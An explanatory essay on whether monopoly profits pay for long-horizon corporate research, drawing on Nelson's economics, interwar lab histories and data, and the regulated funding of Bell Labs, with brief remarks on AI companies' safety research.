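# Monopoly Profits and Long-Horizon Corporate Research, from Bell Labs to AI Safety Teams

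## The claim that monopoly profits pay for distant research

Industrial research is the scientific and engineering work that companies carry out with their own staff and mostly their own money. Most of it improves products that are already on sale or close to it. A small share is long-horizon research, which may take many years to benefit the firm or may never do so. Several of the laboratories best known for such work belonged to firms that faced little competition at the time: the telephone company AT&T, the computer maker IBM, the copier maker Xerox and, later, Google. People often infer from this pattern that protection from competition allows a firm to fund research that may take decades to pay off, while competitive pressure forces other firms to focus on next quarter's sales.

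Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, is the usual example. In *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, the historian of physics Michael Riordan (2010) attributes its freedom to AT&T's regulated monopoly on US telephone service. A few pennies of every dollar that callers paid for toll calls went to research and development, and this steady funding let managers back projects that might not help the company's profits for decades. In 1946 John Bardeen, a physicist there, set out to explain why a semiconductor amplifier had failed. He suspected that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the electric field, and the laboratory encouraged him and Walter Brattain to study these surface states. More than a year later, a chance discovery led them to the transistor. Riordan gives the same explanation for research at General Electric and IBM, which also held "lucrative monopolies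 or near-monopolies", and he dates Bell Labs' trouble from the break-up of AT&T in 1984, when the company had to compete.

The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, generalized the claim in his 2014 book *Zero to One*. In a passage quoted in TheBlaze's *Why does one of the world's most successful entrepreneurs believe monopolies are the key to human progress* (2014), he argues that a business under perfect competition watches today's margins so closely that it cannot plan for a distant future, and that only monopoly profits free a business to do so. A longer extract on the blog Slate Star Codex contrasts Google, his model, with the restaurant trade, where competition pushes people toward ruthlessness. Thiel defines a monopoly as a company so good at what it does that nobody else offers a close substitute, and he excludes "government favorites". AT&T, the best-known example for the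 claim, hardly fits this definition from its best-known advocate. Harvard Magazine's *Peter Thiel on Why Monopolies Matter* reports that he also told an audience at Harvard Business School that monopolies are bad when they turn into rent collectors. On his account, then, high profits allow a company to do distant research but do not oblige it to.

The same claim appears in policy disputes. *The National Economic Council Gets It Wrong* (2023), from the Washington think tank ITIF, contrasts Joseph Schumpeter, who held that temporary monopolists have both the means and the incentive to innovate, with Kenneth Arrow, who expected more innovation from competitive markets. It then cites President Obama's economic advisers in support of Schumpeter.

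### Terms

The US National Science Foundation defines basic research as research that seeks fuller knowledge of a subject "without specific applications in mind". Applied research aims at a specific, recognized need. Basic research usually has a long horizon, but applied research can have one too, as when a firm spends fifteen years on a single product it specified from the start. Basic research can also produce useful results quickly. Bardeen's basic physics work on surface states gave AT&T something useful within two years.

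Economic profit, or rent, is income above what is needed to keep capital and labour in their present use. Suppose a firm takes in $100 million and spends $80 million, leaving an accounting profit of $20 million. If its owners could have earned $12 million by investing their capital elsewhere at similar risk, the economic profit is $8 million, which is the most the firm could lose without giving them a reason to move their capital. Organizational slack is money, staff or time beyond what current operations require. Economic profit and slack often go together, but a very profitable firm has little slack if it pays everything out to shareholders, and a firm that has just raised a large sum from investors can have plenty before it earns anything.

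A spillover is a benefit of research that goes to people or firms that did not pay for it. In the standard case, described in the San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998), a firm discovers a better product or process and other firms copy it, which raises the return to society but not to the discoverer. Appropriability is the share of a discovery's value that the firm paying for the research can keep, and it can be small. In *What Next?*, the published version of a lecture, Microsoft computer scientist Gray (1999) credits AT&T with the transistor and the Unix operating system, and Xerox with Ethernet and the graphical interface, but observes that companies such as Intel, Sun, Apple and Microsoft got the main commercial benefits.

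### Nelson's argument of 1959

The economist Richard Nelson gave the reasoning its standard form in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, published in 1959 while he was at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A firm pursues an invention only if it expects the revenue to exceed the cost, and the cost depends on how much science already exists, because an inventor who knows more goes down fewer dead ends. A firm may therefore be right not to develop a product even when demand for it is great. Albuquerque (2008) emphasizes this point in *Apresentação*, which introduces the paper to Brazilian readers. An applied project is enough if the missing knowledge is cheap to get; otherwise somebody has to do basic research first, and Nelson asks whether a private firm will.

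Nelson expected that firms in a competitive industry would mostly not pay for basic research. Nobody can tell beforehand where a basic result will prove useful, and it may well be in an industry where the firm that funded the work sells nothing. The results tend to be facts and natural laws, which Nelson considered unpatentable, and much of their value is as an input to other people's research. A firm with close rivals must therefore keep such findings secret to profit from them, which wastes knowledge that others could use at no extra cost. The long wait for results also matters a great deal to a firm worried about its survival, and firms without the resources to run many projects at once cannot spread the risk.

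A firm with a broad technological base has more reason to fund distant research, because it can expect to use the results "whatever direction the path of research may take". Nelson's example was the chemist Wallace Carothers, whose research at Du Pont began with no particular practical objective and led to nylon. Du Pont judged that any breakthrough in a new field of chemistry would probably be worth something to a company like itself. Nelson thought a monopolist had a further advantage, since it can store a finding until a commercial use appears, with less fear that a rival will find one first. He was right to treat breadth and monopoly separately, because a firm can sell in many markets without dominating any of them, and a monopolist in a single market may have no use for discoveries outside it.

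A simple inequality captures most of this. (The notation and the numbers are illustrative, not Nelson's.) Say a project costs C today and yields benefits worth V, to everybody together, in T years. Let a be the share of V that the firm can keep, r the yearly discount rate, and s the chance, each year, that the firm holds on to the market position it needs in order to use the result. A profit-seeking firm goes ahead only if

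a × V × sᵀ / (1 + r)ᵀ > C

A hypothetical project costs $10 million and yields $100 million in benefits to society twenty years later. At a discount rate of 5 percent, those benefits are worth about $38 million today, so the project is worth doing. A narrow firm that expects to keep a fifth of the benefits values the project at $7.5 million and declines, even if its position is safe. A broad firm that expects to keep two fifths values it at $15 million and proceeds. But if the broad firm has a 5 percent chance each year of losing its position, the value drops to $5.4 million and it declines too.

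The inequality does not include the firm's cash holdings. If outside investors could judge a research project as well as the managers can, a poor firm would raise the money for a good project and a rich firm would still turn down a bad one. Spare cash matters only if one of these outcomes fails to occur. Perhaps outsiders cannot assess a twenty-year project and so will not finance it, or perhaps managers spend on research that the owners would veto if they looked closely.

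There is decent evidence for the part of the argument about breadth. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) used 13,708 yearly observations of French firms from 2000 to 2006, with spending on basic and applied research recorded separately, and found that firms active in more industries put a larger proportion into basic research. The paper then fitted a model of the whole economy to the data. In the model, firms fail to take account of 68 percent of the spillovers from basic research across industries. Total research is not far below the ideal amount, but there is too much applied work and too little basic. The pattern across firms is close to a direct observation, while the 68 percent figure depends on the model. Because the firms are compared by breadth, the pattern supports Nelson on that point but provides little evidence about monopoly.

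In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) concedes that he had been wrong to think basic science could not be patented, since much of it can be. He had also been "partly captive" to the idea that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses, until his own study of the transistor changed his mind. Both corrections weaken the link between basic research and market dominance. A firm that patents a scientific finding can keep more of its value without being broad or dominant, and a firm that has its scientists work on problems in its own technology can expect to use more of the results.

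Others doubt that the shortfall is as large as the theory implies. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much*, notes that American firms spend $463 billion a year on research and development, compared with $138 billion from the public sector, which is odd if firms can keep so little of the benefit. The essay still holds that total spending falls well short of the ideal. Part of the reason firms spend so much is that most of the money goes to development. Gray guessed that only about 1 percent of the leading computing companies' research and development budgets went to long-term research unconnected to any near-term product. The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, objects on historical grounds. It places Nelson and Arrow in a tradition going back to Francis Bacon, and argues that the evidence never supported the tradition's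 central idea, that government money produces science and science produces growth. Cato is criticizing public funding, but its objection also applies to the monopoly claim, because if ordinary firms do enough science unaided, they need neither a subsidy nor a monopoly. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reviews several theoretical objections to public support but still sides with Nelson, with the presumption that markets alone put too little into new knowledge.

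### Four channels

"Monopoly money" can mean at least four things, and the popular claim runs them together.

The simplest explanation is that monopolies have spare cash. The economist Arnold Kling, in *Google and Bell Labs*, reposts a reader's comment that Google's core business "prints so much money that investors aren't inclined to ask too many questions" about its side projects. Thiel makes a similar point, according to the magazine Reason, when he describes dominant firms using their profits to pay staff above the market rate and invest heavily in new products. On this account, research continues for as long as the firm has money to spare.

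Nelson's channel is capture of the benefits, represented by a larger *a* in the inequality. The firm pays for research because it expects to keep enough of the value, regardless of how much cash it has. Gray's list of inventions that enriched other companies is awkward for this account but doesn't refute it, because the account depends on the share AT&T and Xerox expected to keep when they paid for the work.

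Security of position works through s. Basic research is a very long-term investment, and AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, a summary of an article by the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, links it to firms that can plan further ahead. A firm can have security without high profits, or high profits without security. A water company may earn a modest return and face no threat of being displaced, while a drug maker whose one patent expires in three years may be extremely profitable and have almost no future to plan for.

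Firms can also have political or regulatory reasons to fund research. A regulator may approve prices that let a company recover the cost of research from its customers, or a dominant company may support admired science in the hope of keeping the government friendly. In the first case, customers who have no other supplier pay for the research as an approved expense, so the money is not strictly profit, and the firm's economic profit could be zero.

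These channels lead to different expectations when conditions change:

| Channel | (a) Profits fall, position secure | (b) Profits stay high, rivals threaten | (c) Regulation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare cash | Research shrinks | Research continues until profits fall | Research moves only as far as profits do |
| Capture of benefits | Research holds if the firm stays broad | Work that rivals could use shrinks or turns secret | A break-up or forced licensing cuts research; stronger patents raise it |
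| Security of position | Research holds | The most distant projects go first, while cash is still plentiful | Opening the market cuts research; protecting it lengthens the horizon |
| Political or regulatory reasons | Research holds while the rule or the pressure lasts | Research holds at first, then may fade as the firm looks less like a monopoly | Research changes quickly, even at steady profits |

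Arrow's side of the debate would expect rivals to push a firm to do more research, but all four rows leave out that possibility.

The Bell Labs case can't show which row is right. Before 1984 AT&T had steady funding, a wide range of communications technology in which to use discoveries, a secure position and a regulator that supported the arrangement. In Riordan's account, it then lost the guaranteed funding and faced direct competition at the same time, so every channel predicts the decline that followed. Riordan also credits the Cold War and ample military funding with part of the golden age of industrial laboratories, and neither is a monopoly profit. Firms where these conditions changed at different times are better tests. IBM and Xerox dominated their markets without a regulator setting their prices, and Google's advertising profits stayed high after serious rivals in AI had appeared.

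Safety research inside AI companies, meaning work on preventing harm from AI systems, raises Nelson's concern that a company can't capture all the benefits of the research it funds. Rivals can copy a published method for making a model more reliable, and much of the benefit of preventing an accident goes to people who aren't customers. This leaves open who will pay for the work and for how long.

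## Why firms pay for science: the first laboratories and later explanations

At the start of the twentieth century, American companies did very little research and development, and no scientific research of their own. By 1940 some of them employed thousands of laboratory staff, and scientists at General Electric and AT&T had won Nobel Prizes. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2022) finds that the companies behind this change tended to be market leaders, which fits the monopoly claim. But the managers in its case histories turned to research because their products needed fixing and nobody outside the company could tell them how, rather than to find a use for surplus money.

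### Three early laboratories

General Electric opened its laboratory in 1900. It had nearly 90 percent of American lamp sales, but the Edison patents had expired in 1894 and German chemists were developing other kinds of lamp. GE's bulbs also blackened with use, and trial and error had stopped helping. One theory was that water vapour inside the bulb caused the blackening. The chemist Irving Langmuir showed that the tungsten filament was evaporating in the heat, so even a perfect vacuum would have done little to extend the lamp's life. He proposed filling the bulb with an inert gas to scatter the evaporated particles, and GE had gas-filled lamps by 1913. The same work led to Langmuir's fundamental discoveries in surface chemistry.

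In 1907 AT&T had about half of the telephone exchange market, and it wanted to carry calls across the continent. It had lost a patent fight with an inventor at Columbia University over the loading coil, a device that long-distance lines needed. In 1913 it bought the rights to the Audion, a vacuum tube that Lee De Forest had invented to detect radio signals. The tube was erratic. A blue haze formed inside it and the filaments broke. De Forest did not understand how the tube worked or realize that it could amplify a signal, so AT&T could not buy that understanding from him. AT&T scientist H. D. Arnold and a team of 25 researchers spent two years making the tube reliable, and in 1915 AT&T used the improved tubes as amplifiers on its line from New York to San Francisco.

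Du Pont had run laboratories for its explosives business since the early 1900s, but it came to basic research later, when its research director Charles Stine started a programme in the late 1920s. Carothers, Nelson's example of undirected research, joined that programme. Arora and colleagues attribute a more commercial motive to Du Pont. Its paints, rubbers and rayon all consisted of polymers, which are very long molecules, and it studied polymers to improve these products. Both accounts can be right if managers chose the field and left Carothers to choose the questions. Du Pont's research budget rose from $2 million in 1925 to $5.5 million in 1930.

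These companies couldn't get the science they needed from American universities. Many teachers of electrical engineering had only a bachelor's degree, and in the early 1920s all the universities together contributed about nine papers a year to the main American journal in the field. A survey published in 1938 found that the top 150 universities spent an average of $333,333 on research, while AT&T spent $15.4 million on research and development in 1935. Companies could also hire contract laboratories. The Mellon Institute, which opened in 1913, did research for a fee and developed a successful antifreeze for Union Carbide. But contract research worked best on standard problems that the client could specify in advance, and the client needed its own scientists to specify them.

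Historians often cite antitrust law as another motive, because a dominant company that bought up other people's inventions risked prosecution and it was safer to invent things itself. This is plausible, but the case histories offer little direct support. AT&T was still buying important patents in 1913. GE's antitrust settlement of 1911 did affect research, but mainly at Westinghouse, its smaller competitor. GE had to license its lamp patents to Westinghouse, and the two had to share technical information, which left Westinghouse with less reason to do its own lamp research.

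Companies without a pressing scientific problem mostly did not fund scientific research. Western Union, the telegraph company, agreed in 1879 to keep out of the telephone business and went on improving its wires. A 1921 directory of prominent American scientists listed 26 at AT&T and none at Western Union.

### Evidence from 466 companies

Case histories can mislead because historians tend to write about the laboratories that succeeded. Arora and colleagues therefore collected data on the scientific papers, laboratory staff and prominent scientists of 466 American companies between 1926 and 1940. The sample includes the country's largest corporations, their subsidiaries and other listed companies, all of which patented in fields that drew on science. Two thirds of the companies ran a laboratory and 43 percent published at least one paper, but the ten largest laboratories employed half of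 all the laboratory staff. Paper counts are a rough measure of a company's science. For example, Arora and colleagues could match only 21 papers to Du Pont, which had more than 3,000 people in its laboratories.

In their theory, research makes each later invention cheaper by guiding inventors toward promising directions. Suppose a research programme costs $10 million and takes $1 million off the cost of each new product. The programme pays off only if the company expects to release more than ten products. A company at the technological frontier has nobody to imitate, so it must invent more than its followers and therefore gains more from research. If its new products also reduce the payoff to a follower's inventions, the follower may reasonably do no research.

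The study identified companies at the frontier by whether their patents cited scientific articles. Among companies of similar size in the same industry, those with such patents published about nine times as many papers as the rest and had 2.9 times as many laboratory staff. The measure depends on only 237 citations in some 92,000 patents, but two other measures of technical leadership showed the same pattern.

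The weakness of American universities mattered too. The study compared European and American publications from 1900 to 1920 in the sciences that each company's patents relied on. AT&T relied heavily on physics and chemistry, where Europe had a large lead, while the General Ice Cream Corporation relied on biology, where the lead was smaller. Companies that relied on sciences where Europe's lead was one standard deviation larger published about twice as many papers. Nearly all of this difference came from companies at the frontier, and mostly from those in industries with limited competition.

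The results on size support the monopoly claim less than they first appear to. Within this sample, a company with twice the assets had roughly twice the papers, laboratory staff and prominent scientists, so the largest companies did about as much science per dollar of assets as mid-sized ones.

Companies in industries that the economist Clair Wilcox had classed as competitive published about a third as many papers as companies of similar size elsewhere, and had about 60 percent as many laboratory staff. The evidence that market share mattered is weaker. Companies with a market share one standard deviation higher published 2.7 times as many papers but had only 4 percent more laboratory staff. When the calculation included size, market share and competition together, the estimated link between market share and papers fell to a third of its earlier value and was no longer statistically distinguishable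 from zero.

Arora and colleagues present all of these findings as associations. They used market shares from 1926 to 1930 to reduce the chance that research was raising the shares, but GE's laboratory was already 26 years old when the data begin, and better lamps had helped GE keep its customers. The main regressions also leave out profits. Size still mattered after accounting for sales relative to assets, which they treat as a measure of liquidity, but a company can have high sales and no spare cash.

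Investors seemed to value the research. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's stock of papers, relative to its assets, was associated with a 9 percent higher market-to-book ratio. This is weak evidence against the idea that managers of rich companies were spending money on science that their shareholders would have vetoed.

### Learning from other people's science

The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal proposed another reason in articles of 1989 and 1990. Published science is free to read, but a company can't use it without people who know the field well enough to notice a result, judge it and adapt it. A company gets such people partly by doing research. Cohen and Levinthal called this ability absorptive capacity. In simplified form,

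usable knowledge = own research + γ × (research done elsewhere)

where γ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the company's own research. Spillovers, which Nelson expected to discourage research, can in this account also encourage it, because a company that does no research can't pick up what its rivals and the universities publish.

The Audion illustrates this, since AT&T owned the rights to a promising tube that was close to useless until its own scientists understood it. Later data also offer some support. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, followed 3,807 American manufacturing companies from 1980 to 2015. When other companies working on similar technology had a 10 percent larger stock of papers, a company published about 2.8 percent more. This is consistent with research helping a company learn from others, although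 a promising new field could also have prompted everyone to publish more at once.

The early history is harder to square with the theory. If companies do research in order to absorb university science, they should do most where the universities are strong. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, the published version of the interwar study, stress that American corporate research began while American universities were behind. I think the objection is weaker than it looks, because

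Europe had plenty of science for American firms to absorb. Langmuir trained in Germany and adapted a German pump to get the vacuum he needed. The interwar data define a gap in American science as a European lead, so a wide gap means that Europe was far ahead. The study's answer is that the First World War disrupted the flow of European knowledge, but GE and AT&T had hired their scientists before the war began.

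### Being first, and finding things by accident

In a 1990 article on why firms pay for basic research, Nathan Rosenberg emphasized the advantage of moving first. A company can profit from a discovery without owning it forever, because a few years' lead may be enough to win customers and learn to make the product cheaply while competitors are still studying the research. Rosenberg also observed that companies often do basic research without planning to. They set out to solve a practical problem and find that nobody understands the underlying science, which is roughly what happened to Langmuir.

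The later data fit the idea of a head start. Companies published more when their own patents cited papers less than about five years old, but not when the patents cited older ones. The length of a head start can vary. Arora and colleagues quote a former Bell Labs researcher, Andrew Odlyzko, who compared two discoveries. Chester Carlson invented xerography in 1937, and when Xerox brought it to market in 1950, so few others were interested that the company could patent a whole range of related techniques. When IBM scientists announced high-temperature superconductivity in 1987, other groups made important further discoveries within weeks. Two examples from different fields can't establish a trend, but IBM would have had to share any profits with the other groups that held patents.

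Accidental discoveries are a weaker motive, since only a broad company of the kind Nelson described has much chance of using them.

### Scientists who accept lower pay

Many scientists like to choose their own problems and publish the results, and some will take a lower salary in return. The economist Scott Stern tested this in a 2004 study by surveying biologists who were finishing a first postdoctoral fellowship and had several job offers each. He compared the offers that the same person had received. Comparing salaries across companies would not have worked, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom.

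The sample was small, with 164 offers to 66 people (Williams 2015, *Scientific workforce*, MIT course notes). Across the whole sample, salary had almost no relation to scientific freedom. Among offers to the same person, the science-oriented jobs paid about 17 percent less (a coefficient of −0.19 on log salary). The result was similar when Stern left out academic jobs.

In Stern's model, for a scientist of given ability, the difference in pay between a science-oriented job and another job is

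φb − t

Here b is the extra value the scientist produces in the science-oriented job, φ is the share of it the scientist receives in pay, and t is what the freedom is worth to the scientist. A negative difference means that t exceeds φb. If scientists receive any of the extra value, t is larger than the observed discount. Scientists may value the freedom that much because published papers help them get their next job.

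This saving is limited. If a biologist would work for $100,000 a year without the freedom to publish and $80,000 with it, the company gains only if that freedom costs it less than $20,000 a year in lost time, equipment and findings given away. That could cover some papers and a side project, but not a laboratory for work the company never expects to use. AI companies may have a similar reason to let safety researchers publish.

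Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein used Stern's result to explain why universities do early research. In Williams's example, a drug will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed. At the tenth stage, wages are trivial compared with the drug's value, so a company should own the project and direct it closely. At the first stage, success is worth much less because nine more stages could still fail, so it makes sense to save on wages by letting scientists work as they like. But the scientists may prefer questions with no commercial value, and a company that copies the university to save on wages takes the same risk.

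### Reputation

Published research can also impress people outside the company. A drug regulator or a doctor may trust a peer-reviewed paper more than a sales brochure, and investors may take good papers as a sign of good staff. This motive favours research close to a product, such as a clinical trial, over work with a distant payoff.

Arora and colleagues point to an indirect test of whether companies publish mainly for reputation. If so, citations from competitors should raise a company's market value, because they confirm that the work is good. In the data, more citations from competitors' patents went with a lower market value. This result is an average across manufacturing, so reputation could still matter in industries such as drugs, where a regulator has to approve the product.

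### When competitors use the research

When a spillover benefits a competitor, the company can lose sales to a product that its own research helped to create. A company then has reason to add to its research until

saving on its own inventions − profit lost to competitors' inventions = cost of the extra research

Arora and colleagues measured both uses through patents. A company's patent citing one of its own papers counts as own use. A citation from another company's patent counts as competitors' use, with more weight if the two companies sell in the same markets. Most outside use was fairly harmless. Among companies with cited papers, a company's papers received an average of 8.6 citations a year from other companies' patents, but only 3.1 after the weighting, compared with 3.9 from its own patents. The papers a company cited in its own patents also leaked the most, drawing 1.1 outside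 citations each, against 0.1 for its other papers.

A 10 percent rise in a company's use of its own research was associated with a little under 1 percent more papers, and a 10 percent rise in competitors' use of that research with about 1.5 percent fewer. At average values, one more citation by the company itself was associated with 0.33 more papers a year, and one more by a competitor with 0.21 fewer. On these figures, about two more citations by the company would offset three more by competitors.

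When a field becomes promising, research and citations could rise everywhere at once, hiding some of the harm. To correct for this, the study used changes in tax credits, which make it cheaper for competitors to invent without making the science more promising. The estimated harm from competitors' use then roughly doubled. The study made no such correction for companies' use of their own research, so that estimate may be too high. The study does not claim that either estimate is causal. The published version, *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021), concludes that companies are likely to reduce the share of research in their R&D as they become more sensitive to competitors using it.

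The 2020 manuscript also suggests that these changes could explain up to 40 percent of the fall in corporate publishing between 1980 and 2015. This is probably too high, because the calculation multiplies the roughly 350 percent rise in competitors' use by the elasticity, a shortcut that works only for small changes. When the calculation uses logarithms, as the model does, the same estimates imply about 13 percent fewer papers after allowing for own use, compared with an observed fall of about 60 percent in papers relative to sales.

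By then, companies could also draw on university research, an alternative that GE and AT&T had lacked. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) reports that universities increasingly concentrated on research and large corporations on development. AI has been an exception. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) found that large technology companies increased their presence at the main AI conferences after 2012.

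### Which motives survive a fall in profits

Profits can fall because customers buy less of everything or because competitors take customers and force prices down. During the Depression, AT&T's spending on research and development fell by a third, from $23.2 million in 1930 to $15.4 million in 1935, while Du Pont's rose from $5.5 million to $6.6 million. Under the license contract, AT&T funded part of its research through a charge on its operating companies' revenue, so a slump could reduce the budget without any new competitor. Du Pont's increase shows that research budgets don't always fall in a slump, though two companies are too few to support a general rule.

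The wish to improve a core product is the motive for research that weakens least when a firm loses its monopoly profits. GE turned to science when its patents had expired and other lamps threatened its sales. Saving one cent per bulb is worth $10,000 on a million bulbs whether the margin on each is wide or thin, so losing volume weakens this motive more than losing margin does. The company still needs money for the research, and one close to bankruptcy may not have it.

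Absorptive capacity is useful as long as there is outside science worth using, but a company under pressure can save money by keeping enough scientists to follow a field and no longer paying them to open up new ones. Research also continues to help with recruiting, and the discount on salaries matters more when money is short. Regulators still ask for evidence whatever the company earns. But recruitment and reputation justify only a limited amount of research, much of it close to a product.

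The motives for distant research are more fragile, and they depend more on competitors than on profits. A faster competitor shortens the company's head start and makes every leaked result more damaging. The company is also less likely to still be in the right business when an accidental discovery becomes useful. In Physics Today's *Nobel Prize recalls bygone era of big industry science* (2009), Marc Brodsky, a former head of the American Institute of Physics, recalled doing research at a monopoly: "It was long term, but you knew that you could use it." A company can lose that confidence while its profits are still high. When profits fell, managers would first cut the research they supported only because the company could afford it, but neither of the two large studies tested how research responds to profits, so they can't show how much of this research there was.

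## How AT&T's regulated monopoly paid for Bell Labs, 1925 to 1983

Bell Labs became a separate company in 1925, though AT&T had kept a research staff since 1907. AT&T and its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, each owned half of it, as the Supreme Court of California noted in a telephone rate case. AT&T also controlled most of the country's local telephone companies, such as Pacific Telephone and New York Telephone, and ran the long-distance network through a department called Long Lines. The group was known as the Bell System. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 1956 the Bell System controlled 98 percent of American long-distance facilities and 85 percent of local ones, and that Western Electric made more than 90 percent of the country's telephone equipment. Apart from military contracts, most of Bell Labs' money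 came from telephone subscribers, and it reached the Labs in two ways.

### From the telephone bill to the laboratory

AT&T funded research through its license contracts with local telephone companies. Subscribers paid their local company, which paid AT&T a percentage of its revenue, and AT&T passed part of that fee to Bell Labs. The California Public Utilities Commission (1979) dates the first contract of this kind to 1918. In return for the fee, AT&T advised the local companies on running a telephone business. It also promised to conduct fundamental research continuously and to give them the benefits.

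The fee that local companies paid AT&T was 1 percent of revenue in the late 1940s and still was in September 1974. From October 1974, AT&T based the fee on a yearly study of what the services cost. By the early 1980s it could be as high as 2.5 percent, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Effects of Deregulation and Divestiture on Research*, written for the US Congress. The Office compares the arrangement to a research consortium, except that the local companies had little say over how AT&T spent their contributions and could not withdraw.

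Physics Today's *Bell Labs executives express concern over antitrust suit* (1976) reports that about half of the fee paid for AT&T's general functions and the other half went to Bell Labs. This split may explain why AT&T's annual reports show research and development steady at 0.5 percent of operating revenue from 1949 to 1960. Watzinger and colleagues did not know whether the reports covered all of Bell Labs and Western Electric. Half of a 1 percent fee is 0.5 percent of revenue, so the figure is probably AT&T's own payment to Bell Labs and leaves out what Western Electric spent.

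The second route paid for development. Western Electric hired Bell Labs to design specific equipment and recovered the cost through the prices it charged the telephone companies. One large switching system, the No. 4 ESS, cost Western Electric over $400 million, of which $150 million was for development. Telephone companies that bought such systems recorded them as plant and recovered the price from subscribers over many years.

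Physics Today asked Bruce Hannay, Bell Labs' vice-president for research, why Western Electric did not pay for basic research as well. He answered that nobody could say how much of a basic research programme belonged in the price of a piece of equipment, and that trying to work it out could cause endless trouble over what to charge the telephone companies. Funding basic research with a percentage of revenue avoided this problem, because nobody had to predict which product would use a discovery.

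The two routes kept roughly the same proportions between 1975 and 1982:

| Source of Bell Labs' money | 1975, $ million | 1975 share | 1982 share | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 223.5 | 34% | 32% | Research, early development and systems engineering |
| Western Electric | 320.2 | 49% | 57% | Design of specific equipment |
| Local telephone companies | 62.5 | 10% | 11% | Computer information systems |
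| Government and other | 50.3 | 8% | Not separate | Mostly government contracts |

The 1975 figures come from Physics Today and the 1982 shares from the Office of Technology Assessment. Western Electric's 1982 share included 3 percent for products under government contract.

### What a subscriber paid in 1982

In 1982 the Bell System spent $2.13 billion on research and development, or 3.3 percent of AT&T's $65.1 billion in revenue. AT&T itself spent about $611 million of this, and Western Electric and other subsidiaries spent the rest.

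If a household paid $30 a month, or $360 a year, its local company owed AT&T $9 at the maximum rate of 2.5 percent. About 30 percent of license contract money went to research, a term that here seems to include systems engineering, so Bell Labs received about $2.70. The other $6.30 paid for AT&T's advice and administration.

Applying the same percentages to all of AT&T's revenue gives at most $488 million. This is less than the $611 million AT&T spent, as expected, because Long Lines also contributed. The calculation is approximate because the fee applied to the local companies' revenue, which was smaller than AT&T's total.

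Even the $2.70 overstates what the household paid for long-horizon research, because it includes systems engineering, which is planning how the parts of a network will work together. Research in the narrower sense took about a tenth of Bell Labs' budget, which Physics Today (1991) puts at $1.6 billion in 1981. That tenth was about $160 million, or roughly 90 cents a year from the household. The few pennies per dollar in Riordan's account match spending on all research and development, of which research alone received about a quarter of a penny.

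### An approved cost

State commissions set the price of local service, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversaw interstate rates. Under rate-of-return regulation, a company could charge enough to cover its expenses and earn an approved return on its capital:

allowed revenue = operating expenses + approved rate of return × capital invested

A hypothetical telephone company has $1 billion invested, expenses of $400 million and an approved return of 6.75 percent, the rate Pacific Telephone had reached by the end of the 1950s, according to EBSCO. It may collect $467.5 million, which leaves a profit of $67.5 million. If its expenses include a $5 million license fee to AT&T and AT&T doubles the fee, the company may collect $472.5 million. Subscribers pay the whole increase, and the profit is still $67.5 million. If AT&T stopped doing research altogether, bills would eventually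 fall and the profit would stay the same.

The license fee was closer to an approved cost than to spare profit. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) calls it a "tax" on service revenue and says that state regulators approved it. The company could pay the fee without a surplus, but it needed subscribers who could not leave. If a company with competitors added 1 percent to its prices to pay for long-term research, it would risk losing customers to one that did not.

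Regulators did not approve the fee automatically. In the late 1940s California's commission calculated that Pacific Telephone's share of AT&T's costs was about $2.25 million a year, while the 1 percent fee came to about $2.5 million. It ordered Pacific not to pay more than the lower amount without permission. In the case that followed before the Supreme Court of California, Pacific did not deny that the commission could leave excessive payments out of the rates, but it denied that the commission could dictate the terms of Pacific's contract with AT&T. The company's reply to the California Public Utilities Commission (1949) had made a similar distinction, and had also denied that AT&T dictated to Pacific.

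If a commission refuses to count $250,000 of the fee as a cost and the company pays it anyway, the money comes out of profit. On California's figures, about 90 percent of the fee was an approved cost, and the owners would have paid the other 10 percent. The Kansas commission also refused to count part of Southwestern Bell's payment, and the only issue in an appeal was whether that decision was reasonable. Both disputes concerned a fee that covered all of AT&T's central services, not only research.

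Watzinger and colleagues conclude that rate-of-return regulation gave Bell little reason to cut research. Under the formula, an extra dollar of approved expense brought in exactly one extra dollar of revenue, which gave Bell little reason either to cut research or to increase it. However, prices stayed fixed between rate cases, so a company could cut its research budget and keep the savings until the next case. Profit also depended on the amount of capital invested, so research that led to new exchanges and cables suited the owners better than research that let the company manage with less equipment.

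Regulation thus made research nearly free to AT&T's shareholders, and the company chose to do it for other reasons. The National Research Council credits managers who understood what fundamental research could do for the company. AT&T's political position also mattered, as the 1949 antitrust case later showed.

### A large laboratory with a small research department

A fee set as a percentage of revenue grew with the telephone business. Between 1950 and 1965, the Bell System's operating revenue rose from $3.2 billion to $11 billion, unadjusted for inflation, and Bell Labs' staff grew from 6,000 to 15,000. Bell Labs had almost 16,000 employees in the mid-1970s and about 25,000 in the early 1980s, shortly before it lost 7,000 of them in reorganizations linked to deregulation and the 1984 breakup.

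Most of these people designed equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment estimates that about 10 percent of Bell Labs' resources went to research, which it defines as projects with no specific, short-term benefit in view. This research was mostly applied work on particular problems, with some basic research. The number of researchers grew from about 1,000 in 1960 to 1,200 in 1981, according to the National Research Council. Bell Labs' total staff roughly doubled over those years, so nearly all of the growth was outside research.

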